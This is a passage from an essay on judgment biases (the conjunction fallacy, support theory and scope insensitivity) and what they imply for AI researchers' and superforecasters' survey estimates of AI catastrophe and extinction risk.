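A more radical objection is that there is no mistake because probability theory does not apply to single events. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, stressed that some statisticians use "probability" only for how often something happens in a long series. The mathematician Richard von Mises, for example, denied that his theory had anything to do with whether Germany would one day fight a war with Liberia. Human extinction is also a single event. But if single events have no probabilities, nobody can use the survey's 5% as a probability either. People who do assign probabilities to single events usually accept the view, which Gigerenzer attributes to Bruno de Finetti, that being rational means keeping those probabilities coherent, which includes obeying monotonicity.

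### A joint experiment by opponents

Another dispute concerned the word "and", which can widen a group as well as narrow it. "We invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. If people took "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group, they would be correct to give a higher number than for bank tellers alone. In an unpublished experiment by Ralph Hertwig, 30% of the people who judged "bank tellers and active feminists" asked which meaning applied.

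Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to work together to settle their disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three between-subjects experiments on Linda and on James, a rebellious college dropout from an artistic family. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers or, in various wordings, feminist bank tellers. Hertwig expected the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" to remove the error, and Kahneman expected the error to remain.

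Their first experiment also asked about one unrelated category, high school teachers. Hertwig then proposed a second experiment with no unrelated categories, and Kahneman a third with five. Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated Hertwig's version in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They published their plan beforehand and recruited 1,032 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

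| Average estimate out of 100 women like Linda | Other categories shown | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 2001 | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Second experiment, 2001 | 0 | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Third experiment, 2001 | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Repetition, 2021 | 0 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. To explain the second result, Kahneman suggested that people who see several categories compare them by how typical they are, while people who see only one examine the wording more carefully. Hertwig replied that the choice of other categories can create or remove the error, because it changes the estimates for bank tellers. He accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions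 prevent people from relying on representativeness.

The 2021 repetition was larger and supports Kahneman on this point. Even with nothing to compare, people gave about twice as high a number for feminist bank tellers as for bank tellers, and the clearer phrase made no difference. But Chandrashekar and colleagues found no error for James. People estimated that 18.4 out of 100 people like him were Republicans and about 15 were both Republicans and artists. Mellers and colleagues, who had also found no error for James in their first experiment, suggested that the error is less likely when the two separate categories get similar estimates. In the repetition, estimates for feminists and bank tellers differed by about 49 points, while those for artists and Republicans differed by only 18.

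An ambiguous "and" cannot explain the AI reversal, because the control question uses "causing" to link loss of control to catastrophe. The experiments that showed one category in isolation are still relevant, because nobody in the survey saw the control question beside the broad one. They indicate that seeing a category in isolation does not reliably prevent the error, though adding a detail that fits well does not always produce it.

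### Support from the added detail

People may also confuse how probable a detail is with how much the evidence supports it. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, proposed that people who make conjunction errors are usually judging support correctly and then reporting it as probability. Crupi and colleagues still regard the answer as an error.

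Philosophers call this support confirmation. Evidence e confirms a hypothesis h if it makes h more probable than before:

P(h given e) > P(h)

*An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation* (Fisk, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between inductive confirmation and high probability with Ollie, who has a degree in violin performance. He probably owns an umbrella, but his degree has no bearing on that. The degree does make it much more likely that he gives music lessons. The account therefore predicts more errors when people compare "Ollie is a mountaineer" with "Ollie is a mountaineer and gives music lessons" than when the added detail is that he owns an umbrella.

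When a question contains no background information, one part of the event can support the other. Suppose a researcher thinks people have a 20% chance of losing control of advanced AI, but would raise this to 80% on learning that AI had caused human extinction. Extinction then strongly supports loss of control, so the account predicts higher answers when the question mentions loss of control. If the added detail were instead that at least one AI company had gone bankrupt beforehand, it should not raise the answers, because a bankruptcy is almost certain with or without extinction and so gets no support from it.

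The evidence for this account is mixed. *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy* (Tentori, Crupi and Russo, 2013) separated probability from confirmation in four studies, and errors consistently followed confirmation. But Fisk and colleagues tested 80 people on five problems and found no significant link between how strongly they thought a detail was confirmed and how often they made the error. *Is the Conjunction Fallacy tied to Probabilistic Confirmation?* (Schupbach, 2008) reported errors where the conditions proposed by Crupi and colleagues did not hold, and few errors in some cases where those conditions did hold. *How the conjunction fallacy is tied to probabilistic confirmation* (Tentori and Crupi, 2012) presented new data in reply and argued that Schupbach's results, properly interpreted, do not undermine the account.

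Some of the effect attributed to confirmation may come from relevance. A detail that the evidence supports is usually relevant to the topic, while an umbrella seems out of place in a question about a violinist. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, made added details relevant to the conversation without changing their probability or how well the evidence supported them, and errors became more common. In the control question, loss of control is both relevant to AI catastrophe and supported by it, so the survey cannot separate the effect of relevance from that of confirmation.

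### Probability theory with random noise

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that people reason according to probability theory but make random mistakes. In their model, a person estimates an event's probability by going through cases in memory and counting those in which the event occurred. For each case, the person has a probability d of making an error, either counting the event when it didn't occur or missing it when it did.

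If the event occurs in a proportion p of the cases, the person correctly counts p × (1 − d) of them and wrongly adds (1 − p) × d. The sum of these is the average answer:

average answer = (1 − 2d) × p + d

Noise raises the average estimate for a rare event because there are far more non-occurrences to misread than occurrences. If the true value for the broad question is 5% and the noise, the chance of misreading each case, is 0.10, the average answer is 0.8 × 5% + 10% = 14%.

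The same amount of noise would not reverse the order of the averages. With a true value of 4%, the control question would average 0.8 × 4% + 10% = 13.2%, which is still lower. Costello and Watts also assume that combinations of events are noisier than single events, because people have more to keep track of. If the noise for the control question is 0.13, its average becomes 0.74 × 4% + 13%, or about 16%. The narrower event now gets the higher average, although each person's underlying probabilities are coherent. In this example, a rise in noise from 0.10 to 0.11 would be enough to reverse the order.

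Noise of about 0.12 and 0.17, with the same true values, would reproduce the 2023 means of 16.2% and 19.4%. This is weak support, because the two noise levels can be adjusted to fit almost any pair of means. The medians are harder to explain. With noise of 0.12, even someone who considered AI catastrophe impossible would answer 12% on average, yet at least half of the researchers answered the broad question with 5% or less. Either some people are much less noisy than others, or each person's answers must vary widely around their own average. There are also no past AI catastrophes to remember, so the remembered cases would have to be imagined futures.

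Well before this model, Tversky and Kahneman rejected the idea that a coherent set of beliefs lies beneath people's errors, and suspected that "incoherence is more than skin deep". In *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, Crupi and Tentori (2016) argue against Costello and Watts that noise does not explain conjunction errors. According to Tentori and colleagues, a random-error model implies that errors become more common as the added detail becomes more probable, but their four studies did not show this.

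### Which explanations the AI survey can separate

If the difference in means is not due to chance, it rules out noise that affects both questions equally, because such noise cannot change the order of the averages. The survey's wording also rules out an ambiguous "and". The other explanations all remain possible, because loss of control is a convincing cause, a detail that catastrophe supports, a relevant thing to mention, and an extra idea to keep track of. The survey includes only one question of this kind, so these influences all occur together.

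The spread of the answers does not distinguish between these explanations either. Answers to the control question varied slightly more, which could mean that the question was noisier, that a persuasive story strongly affected only some researchers, or that a minority read the question as conditional.

The survey's public data could provide a partial test, because it includes how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of advanced AI. If the control question works by making people think of a way catastrophe could happen, the reversal should be larger among those who had thought little about the subject. A larger reversal would not be conclusive, because those people might also give noisier answers.

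New questions could distinguish the explanations better. One test would add a likely but unrelated detail, such as the bankruptcy of an AI company. The confirmation and causal accounts predict no reversal, while the noise account allows one because the event still has more parts. Another test would use events that people consider very likely. Noise pulls high probabilities down, so true values of 95% and 94%, with the same noise levels as before, would give average answers of 86% and 83%, which are in the correct order, though a convincing cause could still reverse them.

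Which survey figure is closer to what researchers believe also depends on the explanation. In the noise example, both averages are far above the true values, and the control question's average is more inflated. Fisk and colleagues reason that confirmation, if it has an effect, probably raises the estimate for the detailed event rather than lowering the estimate for the simpler one, which would also make the control question less reliable. But if researchers who received the broad question overlooked loss of control or gave it too little weight, their 5% is too low.

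## Support theory and the effect of listing an event's parts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death in a road accident" and "death as a driver, passenger, cyclist or pedestrian in a road accident" cover the same outcomes, but the second description may bring more of them to mind and so seem more likely. The theory suggests that researchers might give the broad question a low answer because "future AI advances" may not remind them of every way AI could cause a catastrophe.

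### From evidence to probability

In the theory, every description has a degree of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The evidence may consist of remembered cases, reasons, or a resemblance to something familiar. When exactly one of two descriptions must be true, the probability that people give to A rather than B is A's share of the combined support:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

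Suppose a researcher receives the broad question, and an AI catastrophe has a support of 1 while "no such catastrophe" has a support of 19. The researcher's answer is 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%. If the same researcher had instead received the control question, its mention of human inability to control AI might have brought stronger evidence to mind, raising the support for a catastrophe to 2.1 against the same 19. The answer would then have been 2.1 / (2.1 + 19), or about 10%. These answers match the two medians in the survey, even though the researcher knows the same amount about AI in both cases.

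The real effect is probably smaller, because rounding exaggerates the gap between the medians. If support for "no such catastrophe" stays the same, support for a catastrophe has to rise by only about 25% to move from the broad question's 2023 mean of 16.2% to the control question's 19.4%. This figure is rough because the formula describes one person's answer, not a group's average.

### The 1994 theory and its revision

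Psychologists call it unpacking when a list of parts replaces a general description. If A is the general description, and B and C are parts that make up the whole of it without overlapping, the 1994 theory holds that

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) = s(B) + s(C)

The first half means that a list has at least as much support as the general description. Brenner and Koehler (1999) give two reasons for this in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*: a list may remind people of possibilities they had neglected, and may give more weight to the ones they already had in mind. The equals sign means that people judge a list by adding up the support for each item.

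In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death had a particular cause. The average estimate for natural causes as a whole was 58%, but the estimates for heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) added up to 73%. The gap was wider for unnatural causes, with 32% for the whole and a total of 53% for the parts.

In 1997, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky kept the first half of the rule and weakened the second:

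s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

People may still think of a list partly as a single event, so the list can have less support than its items would have in total if people judged them one at a time. To test whether listing an event's parts raises its judged probability, Rottenstreich and Tversky asked one group for the probability that a criminal trial would not result in a guilty verdict, and another group for the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median estimate was higher. According to Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, people who read the general description may not have thought of a hung jury. They also point out that Rottenstreich and Tversky found this kind of effect in only two of the three cases where they predicted it.

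The two versions predict different answers to a survey that lists the causes of AI catastrophe. Suppose that loss of control has a support of 2.1 and all other AI causes together have 0.9. Under the 1994 theory, "loss of control or any other result of AI advances" would have a support of 3, and the answer would be 3/22, or 14%. Under the 1997 theory, the support could be anywhere from 1, as in the broad question, to 3, so the answer could be from 5% to 14%.

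### Whether the theory predicts the reversal

The control question names only one part of the broad question, so it does not unpack it. Neither version of the theory determines whether one part will have more support than the whole, because the inequalities require only that the parts together have at least as much support as the whole.

If the broad question has a support of 1 and its alternative has 19, the answer to the broad question is 5%. Loss of control could then have a support of 0.7 and all other AI causes 0.6, which would give answers of 3.6% and 3.1%. These add up to more than 5%, but neither exceeds it alone. A support of 2.1 for loss of control and 0.9 for other causes also fits the theory, and produces the reversal. Support theory therefore permits the reversal but does not require it. It usually predicts the milder error, subadditivity, which the survey cannot test.

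For a part to receive a higher probability estimate than the whole, the broad question must bring to mind less evidence for a catastrophe of any kind than the control question does for one kind. The phrase "future AI advances" may have had this effect by making many of the AI researchers think of other problems, even though they were surveyed in the autumn of 2023, a few months after two well-publicised open letters about AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that more than half of respondents thought that six scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern, among them the spread of false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality. It is hard to see how false information or inequality would kill everyone, so a researcher who started from these might give a low answer. The control question draws attention to a more obvious route to extinction.

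### Missing branches and crowded alternatives

People notice little of what a description leaves out, as Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed in *Fault trees*. They gave people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, for a car that might not start. They asked how often each branch would be responsible. The full tree had six named branches and one for "all other problems". Some people saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief.

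On the full tree, those three branches and "all other problems" together received about 47%. People who saw the pruned tree should have given all 47% to "all other problems", but they gave it only 14%, and most of the difference went to the remaining branches. Professional mechanics did not do much better. In the same study, a branch seemed more important when it appeared as two separate branches. However, adding detail to the tree had only small effects, so a longer description doesn't reliably raise an estimate.

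Like "all other problems," the phrase "future AI advances" covers many possibilities without naming any. The comparison is limited because the car had already failed and people only had to divide the probability among possible causes, while the AI researchers had to judge whether a catastrophe would happen at all.

People can also overlook possibilities within the alternative to the event they are judging. Brenner and Koehler give the example of five films competing for an Oscar. Someone who judges the chances of one film compares it with "not this film", a description that packs the other four together. Suppose each film has a support of 1, but the other four have a combined support of 3 instead of 4 when packed together. The film being judged then gets 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%. If the same thing happens for each film, the five probabilities add up to 125%.

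Experts also make this error. In 1995, Donald Redelmeier, Koehler and two colleagues described a hospital patient to a group of physicians and asked each physician to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for between one and ten years, and survival for longer. Exactly one of these had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

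Brenner and Koehler note that when people compare just two specific possibilities, such as one film against one other, the two probabilities usually add up to about 100%, so a general tendency to favour whatever the question asks about would not explain the higher totals. The excess appears when the alternative groups several possibilities together. It also grows when there is stronger evidence for each possibility. In a study by Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, people judged the guilt of five murder suspects, and the total was higher when the case file contained stronger evidence against all five. The psychologists suggested that someone with a strong suspect in mind puts less effort into considering the others individually.

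For both the broad question and the control question, the alternative is "no such catastrophe", which includes futures in which AI progress stalls, governments restrict the technology, researchers solve the safety problems, or the systems were never dangerous. If respondents gave these futures too little weight, both medians are too high. This could matter more for the published risk figures than the reversal does, but it would not by itself make the control question's median higher than the broad question's, because the alternatives are nearly the same.

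### Dependence on how the options are divided

A related bias comes from the number of options on offer. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's estimates lean towards giving every listed option an equal share. They suggested that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* combines this starting point with support in a single model. A simplified version is

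answer = w × 1/n + (1 − w) × belief

Here n is the number of options, w is the weight of the starting point and "belief" is what the person would say without the bias.

The broad question and the control question each have two options, since the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The pull towards 50% therefore raises low estimates for both questions but cannot change their order.

A bias towards equal shares may have influenced some answers in the surveys of AI researchers, but a simple model of it does not describe the results well. In 2023, the mean probability for "extremely bad" was 9% when respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of AI, compared with 16.2% for the broad question. The model treats each answer as a weighted average of the respondent's belief and an equal share, which is 20% for the five outcomes and 50% for the broad question. If the underlying belief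 was the same for both questions, the 2023 means imply a weight of 24% on equal shares and a belief of 5.5%. The 2022 means were 14% and 15.7%, which imply a weight of only 6% and a belief of about 14%. There is no obvious reason for researchers to have relied four times as heavily on equal shares a year later. A weight of 24% also implies that nobody would answer the broad question with less than 12%, but at least half of respondents did.

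### When a list lowers the estimate

Other experiments contradict the rule that a list of an event's parts has at least as much support as the general description, and they show when to expect the list to have less.

Some of this evidence concerns the basic formula, which makes the probabilities of A and B add up to 100% if exactly one of them is true. In 1999, Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz reported totals below 100% (superadditivity) for possibilities with little support. For instance, someone who knows nothing about two obscure chemicals might give a 40% chance that the first has the higher freezing point, and another such person might give a 40% chance that the second does. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in their own experiments. They extended support theory to allow for both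 by assuming that people treat the possibility in the question differently from its alternative. People also have little direct evidence about catastrophes that have never happened, so separate estimates of them might add up to too little instead of too much.

*Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2004) found that listing typical examples of a category did not change its estimated probability, while listing atypical ones lowered it. Participants judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths.

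An earlier experiment by Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski shows how this happens. They gave 162 first-year students in England and the United States descriptions, including one of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated how likely Sarah was to hate some types of pets. Others estimated how likely she was to hate "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". Tarantulas are a good example because a girl who hates some pets might well hate them, while horses are a poor example. Two more groups memorised a list of words that included either tarantulas or horses, then answered the general question.

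| Version of the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| No example | 56.2% |
| Good example in the question | 57.3% |
| Poor example in the question | 44.6% |
| Good example in an earlier word list | 55.1% |
| Poor example in an earlier word list | 55.0% |

Only the atypical example in the question made a clear difference, lowering the estimate by about 12 points. Hadjichristidis and colleagues concluded that people judge a category by its typical members, so mentioning a typical example adds nothing, while mentioning an atypical one displaces a more convincing example. The word lists had no effect, so having the example in memory was not enough. The averages cover only seven sets of questions, and the differences were less consistent across sets than across students.

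In the AI survey, the effect of mentioning loss of control should then depend on what researchers already associate with AI catastrophe. If loss of control is their typical example, they will think of it anyway and should give about the same answer to the control question as to the broad one. Mentioning it should raise their answer only if they would not have thought of it but find it convincing once they read it. Sloman and colleagues also found that atypical examples raise an estimate when they have more support than the examples they replace. The reversal fits this account only if many AI researchers normally picture something other than loss of control.

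Extra detail can also make an event harder to take in. Across six studies, Redden and Frederick (2011, *Unpacking Unpacking*) found that unpacking an event often made it seem less likely, especially when the details were already easy to call to mind. They argued that unpacking makes the event less simple, and that people take this as a sign that it is unlikely. The control question describes its cause in eight words and the broad question in three, so this effect should lower the answers to the control question. If the effect was present in the survey, something else outweighed it.

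Even lists of the same length can produce different estimates if one has more varied examples. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, asked people how likely an Italian businessman was to travel in the next month to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague, or some other European city", or to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki, or some other European city". Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, lists of varied examples received higher estimates overall than lists of similar ones. Varied examples may remind people of more of the category, since Marseilles and Helsinki bring to mind more parts of Europe than Budapest and Prague do. A survey that listed an AI takeover, an AI-designed pandemic and a permanent AI-run dictatorship might therefore get higher estimates than one that listed three kinds of AI takeover.

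### Adding support or averaging it

In 1999, Rottenstreich, Lyle Brenner and Sanjay Sood reported the finding that comes closest to the reversal. They gave people a description of Linda, the outspoken woman from the conjunction experiments, and found that "Linda is a journalist" had more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". This violates monotonicity even though the broader description names the narrower one. If people added up the support for the two jobs, the second description could not have less support than the first.

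Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski suggest that people average the support for each possibility when they judge by resemblance. Linda resembles a journalist but not an estate agent, so averaging makes "journalist or estate agent" seem less likely than "journalist" alone. This error did not appear when Rottenstreich and his colleagues asked about a randomly selected American, which encourages people to think about how common each job is. People seem to add the support for each job when they answer that kind of question.

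Averaging could reproduce the AI medians even if no one forgot about loss of control. Suppose a researcher thinks of three ways AI could cause a catastrophe, with supports of 2.1 for loss of control, 0.6 for misuse and 0.3 for accidents in critical systems, against 19 for the alternative. Adding the three supports gives 3, or a probability of 14%. Averaging them gives 1, or a probability of 5%, while loss of control alone gives 10%. A researcher who averages would therefore give the broad question the lower answer despite considering all three possibilities, because the two weaker ones lower the average.

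It is unclear whether AI researchers average in this way. They might, because an AI catastrophe is a single case, like Linda, with no past examples to count. But Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski expect people to add when their judgment depends on reasons, and researchers may well have specific reasons for thinking that AI is dangerous. A question that lists the causes could help distinguish the two explanations. If researchers had forgotten about loss of control, a list that includes it should raise their answers, but if they were averaging, a list of weak causes beside the strong one should leave the answers low.

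### Sums of catastrophe estimates in the forecasting tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 forecast several separate catastrophes and also the total risk, so their answers offer a test of subadditivity on the subject itself. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar, in a post written with the tournament's organisers, reports the superforecasters' medians for the period up to 2100:

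| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear | 4% | 0.074% |
| Non-anthropogenic (such as an asteroid) | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the four | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total risk, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

Support theory predicts that probability estimates for an event's parts will add up to more than the estimate for the whole event. Here the sum is lower than the estimate for the whole, by about an eighth for catastrophe and by more than half for extinction.

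The figures could show a shortfall even if every forecaster was coherent. The four causes leave out others that could kill a tenth of humanity, such as a conventional war or an unforeseen technology. The biological figures are also less comparable with the rest. The tournament's funders worried that discussing engineered diseases might spread dangerous information, so the organisers asked about pathogens only in a survey afterwards. Each biological figure is the sum of two medians from that survey. Overlap between the causes would reduce the shortfall, because the sum counts a future with both a nuclear and a biological catastrophe twice. This effect is small at these probabilities. If the four causes were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 7.8% instead of 7.98%.

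The sums also use medians, and the medians for separate risks need not add up to the median for the total unless forecasters rank in the same order on every risk. In the tournament, people worried about different risks. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) pooled the individual forecasts of superforecasters and experts and converted them into a risk per year from 2023 to 2100. The median for AI was ten times the median for nuclear war, but the 5th percentile for AI was only about a seventh of that for nuclear war. Some participants evidently thought that AI was the main danger, while others thought it had almost no chance of causing extinction.

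Means avoid this problem, so they provide a better test. Grilo's statistics, which exclude forecasts of exactly zero, give these results for extinction:

| Annual risk of extinction | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0129% | 0.00548% | 0.120% |
| Nuclear | 0.00128% | 0.00094% | 0.0208% |
| Non-anthropogenic, without pathogens | 0.00006% | 0.00005% | 0.0084% |
| Sum of the three | 0.0142% | 0.0065% | 0.149% |
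| Extinction from any cause | 0.0287% | 0.0136% | 0.165% |
| Sum as a share of the total | 50% | 48% | 90% |

The parts add up to only half of the total when medians are used, but 90% when means are used. Most of the apparent shortfall in extinction risk therefore comes from using medians. The remaining 10% is a reasonable share for pathogens and every other cause that the three questions left out.

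The means show no sign of subadditivity as strong as in the experiments. For the parts to exceed the whole by a quarter, as they did for natural causes of death, the missing causes would need an average risk of about 0.06% a year, nearly three times the figure for nuclear war. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from pathogens was well below their median for extinction from nuclear war. Weaker subadditivity remains possible, and the test is fragile because a few people's forecasts dominate the means. The highest forecast for extinction from any cause was 4.04% a year, which amounts to a 96% chance by 2100 and accounts for about a sixth of the mean. A better test would compare each participant's forecast for extinction from any cause with the sum of their forecasts for the separate causes.

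The tournament also gave people far more opportunity to be consistent than a survey does. Forecasters worked on their forecasts for months, wrote down their reasons, and could correct their estimates if they noticed that the parts added up to more than the total. The researchers in the AI survey saw one question each, so the tournament does not show that the survey answers were free of subadditivity.

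### All tasks and all occupations

In the AI survey, the largest effect that might come from listing parts is the gap between the forecasts for automating all tasks and all occupations. The combined answers of 1,714 respondents gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047, while those of 774 respondents gave a 50% chance of automating all occupations by 2116. The dates for a 10% chance were closer, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations.

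This gap has the same logical structure as the reversal. If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, the occupations question covers the broader event and should get the higher probability for any given date, but it got the lower one. Grace and colleagues found gaps of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2022, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

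Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Many answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77) or healthcare (56).

Support theory predicts that these preliminary questions would lead respondents to forecast later dates. Full automation by a given year requires machines to be able to do every job, and the alternative, that at least one job remains, has many parts: machines still can't replace surgeons, or AI researchers, or somebody else. The earlier questions made respondents think of several of these parts, including the one they found most convincing. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking the alternative lowers the probability people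 assign to an event, and a lower probability for each year means a later forecast date. The account based on typical examples also suggests later dates, because respondents chose the last example themselves and presumably had good reasons for it.

In the experiment with Sarah, examples had an effect only when they appeared inside the question, not before it. But those students had only memorised a list of words, whereas the AI researchers had to estimate a date for each occupation, which takes more thought and gives them numbers to compare their later answer with. A person who has just said that machines will not replace surgeons for 60 years can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations.

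The occupations forecast may also be later because its question did not include the instruction to assume undisrupted science, or because some respondents thought about adoption instead of feasibility. Grace and colleagues add that some may have thought that occupations include physical work and that tasks do not. The survey cannot separate these explanations from the effect of thinking through examples. The surveyors could isolate that effect by giving the occupations question to two random groups and asking only one of them about surgeons and truck drivers first.

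## Why estimates respond weakly to time span and size

A description of a catastrophe specifies a time span, an amount of harm, and a set of causes. People who judge the event by a typical example may give too little weight to the time span and the harm, because the example looks much the same whether it could happen within 10 years or within 1,000. The equal medians for the broad question and the 100-year question appear to show this effect, but whether they do depends on how strongly people normally respond to time spans and how much a 100-year limit should have lowered the answers.

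### An average in place of a sum

Kahneman and the psychologist Shane Frederick proposed in 2002 that extension neglect has the same cause in many kinds of judgment. As Kahneman (2018) explains in the published text of his Nobel lecture, some quantities grow with the size of a set. The value of rescuing a flock of birds depends on how many birds there are, and the total discomfort of a medical procedure depends on how long it lasts. But a typical member of the set comes to mind more easily than the total, so people judge the typical member and report that as the total. Doubling the number of items doesn't change the typical member, so it doesn't change the judgment either.

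Kahneman and Donald Redelmeier found almost no relationship between how long a colonoscopy lasted and how much patients later said they had suffered. The procedures lasted between 4 and 66 minutes. Patients rated their pain every minute and afterwards judged their suffering overall. This overall judgment had a correlation (0 means no relationship, 1 a perfect one) of only 0.03 with the length of the procedure, compared with 0.67 with the average of the pain at the worst moment and in the final moments.

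If people judge a set by the average of its items, adding a poor item can lower their judgment of the whole, which violates monotonicity. Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a set of 24 pieces of dinnerware in good condition, or for the same 24 pieces plus 16 more, of which 9 were broken. People who saw only one set offered an average of $33 for the smaller set and $23 for the larger, although the larger had seven more good pieces.

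### The bird study and its critics

The best-known study of scope insensitivity concerns migratory birds that drown in oil ponds. In 1993, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups how much their households would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the payment by 10%. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch reported a similar result in Toronto, where people would pay almost as much to clean up the lakes in one small region of Ontario as to clean up all the lakes in the province.

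Economists have raised several objections to reading such results as errors. A household has a limited budget and may reasonably value the first few thousand birds more than the next few thousand, so there is no reason to expect a payment of $8,000 for 200,000 birds. Michael Hanemann pointed out that the survey also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. People who relied on these percentages were comparing one small number with another. The payments were also hypothetical. Richard Carson reviewed surveys of this kind in 1997 and found that most showed higher payments for larger benefits, which makes the bird study an extreme case.

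The objection about hypothetical payments is the weakest, because John List found violations like those in the dinnerware study when people bought sets of baseball cards in a real market. Kahneman replies that explanations designed for payment surveys, including Raymond Kopp's, cannot account for patients who ignore the length of a painful procedure. This is a good reason to suspect that both kinds of neglect have a common cause, but we can't infer from it how strong the neglect will be for any particular question. Carson's review suggests that the strength varies a great deal.

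*Frozen by stress*, a study of how stress affects scope insensitivity, describes two findings that suggest when to expect more of it. People respond to the duration of familiar experiences but not of unfamiliar ones. And in an experiment by Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich, people offered about the same donation to save one panda as to save four when the pandas were presented in a way that aroused emotion. Human extinction is both unfamiliar and upsetting, but these experiments measured reactions and donations rather than probability estimates. Economists' main defense of a flat response is that people have limited budgets, which don't constrain probability estimates. A flat response can still be correct if nearly all of the risk falls early in the period.

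### Judging one version or several

People give size more weight when they can compare versions. Those who saw both of Hsee's dinnerware sets consistently offered more for the larger one. Kahneman expects size to matter when people know the size, are reminded that it is relevant, and can detect that their first impression ignored it. All three conditions hold when the same person judges several sizes, and they are least likely to hold when a person judges a single case and nobody mentions its size.

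The researchers who received the 100-year question were somewhere in between. The question stated the period, but they had no other period to compare it with.

People can answer inconsistently even when they see both versions. In an experiment by Kahneman and three colleagues, people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed. When asked which experience they would rather repeat, a substantial majority chose the longer one, not noticing that it contained all the pain of the shorter one plus more.

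When people do respond to size, they tend to add its effect to their other impressions when they should multiply. Kahneman found this pattern across several experiments in which participants judged many combinations of size and other features. Size had a slight effect, as if participants started from an intuitive answer and then adjusted it a little. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe stays the same, ten times as many years should raise a probability of 0.1% to about 1%, and one of 2% to about 18%. Someone who adds a fixed amount for the longer period might raise both by one percentage point, to 1.1% and 3%.

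### A benchmark for time spans

The figures in that example come from assuming that an event has the same chance, h, of happening in each year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years without it is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. The probability that the event happens at some point during the T years is whatever remains:

P(within T years) = 1 − (1 − h)^T

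A yearly risk of 0.1% gives a total risk of 1.0% over 10 years, 9.5% over 100 years and 63% over 1,000 years. The total grows almost in proportion to time while it is small, then more slowly because it cannot exceed 100%.

The formula also gives a check for a forecast over twice the original period. If the yearly risk stays the same and p is the probability for the first period, the probability for both periods together is 1 − (1 − p)². The check doesn't require knowing the yearly risk.

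### Forecasts of the fall of Assad

Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who ran the forecasting tournaments that first identified superforecasters, tested sensitivity to time with a question about the Syrian civil war. In early 2012, Bashar al-Assad's regime faced mass defections from the army and fighting in the capital, but it had well-armed supporters and powerful allies. Mellers and Tetlock asked some forecasters for the probability that the regime would fall within three months and others for the probability within six. Kahneman predicted that the period would make no difference, because people would weigh the arguments for and against the regime's collapse and report the balance as a probability.

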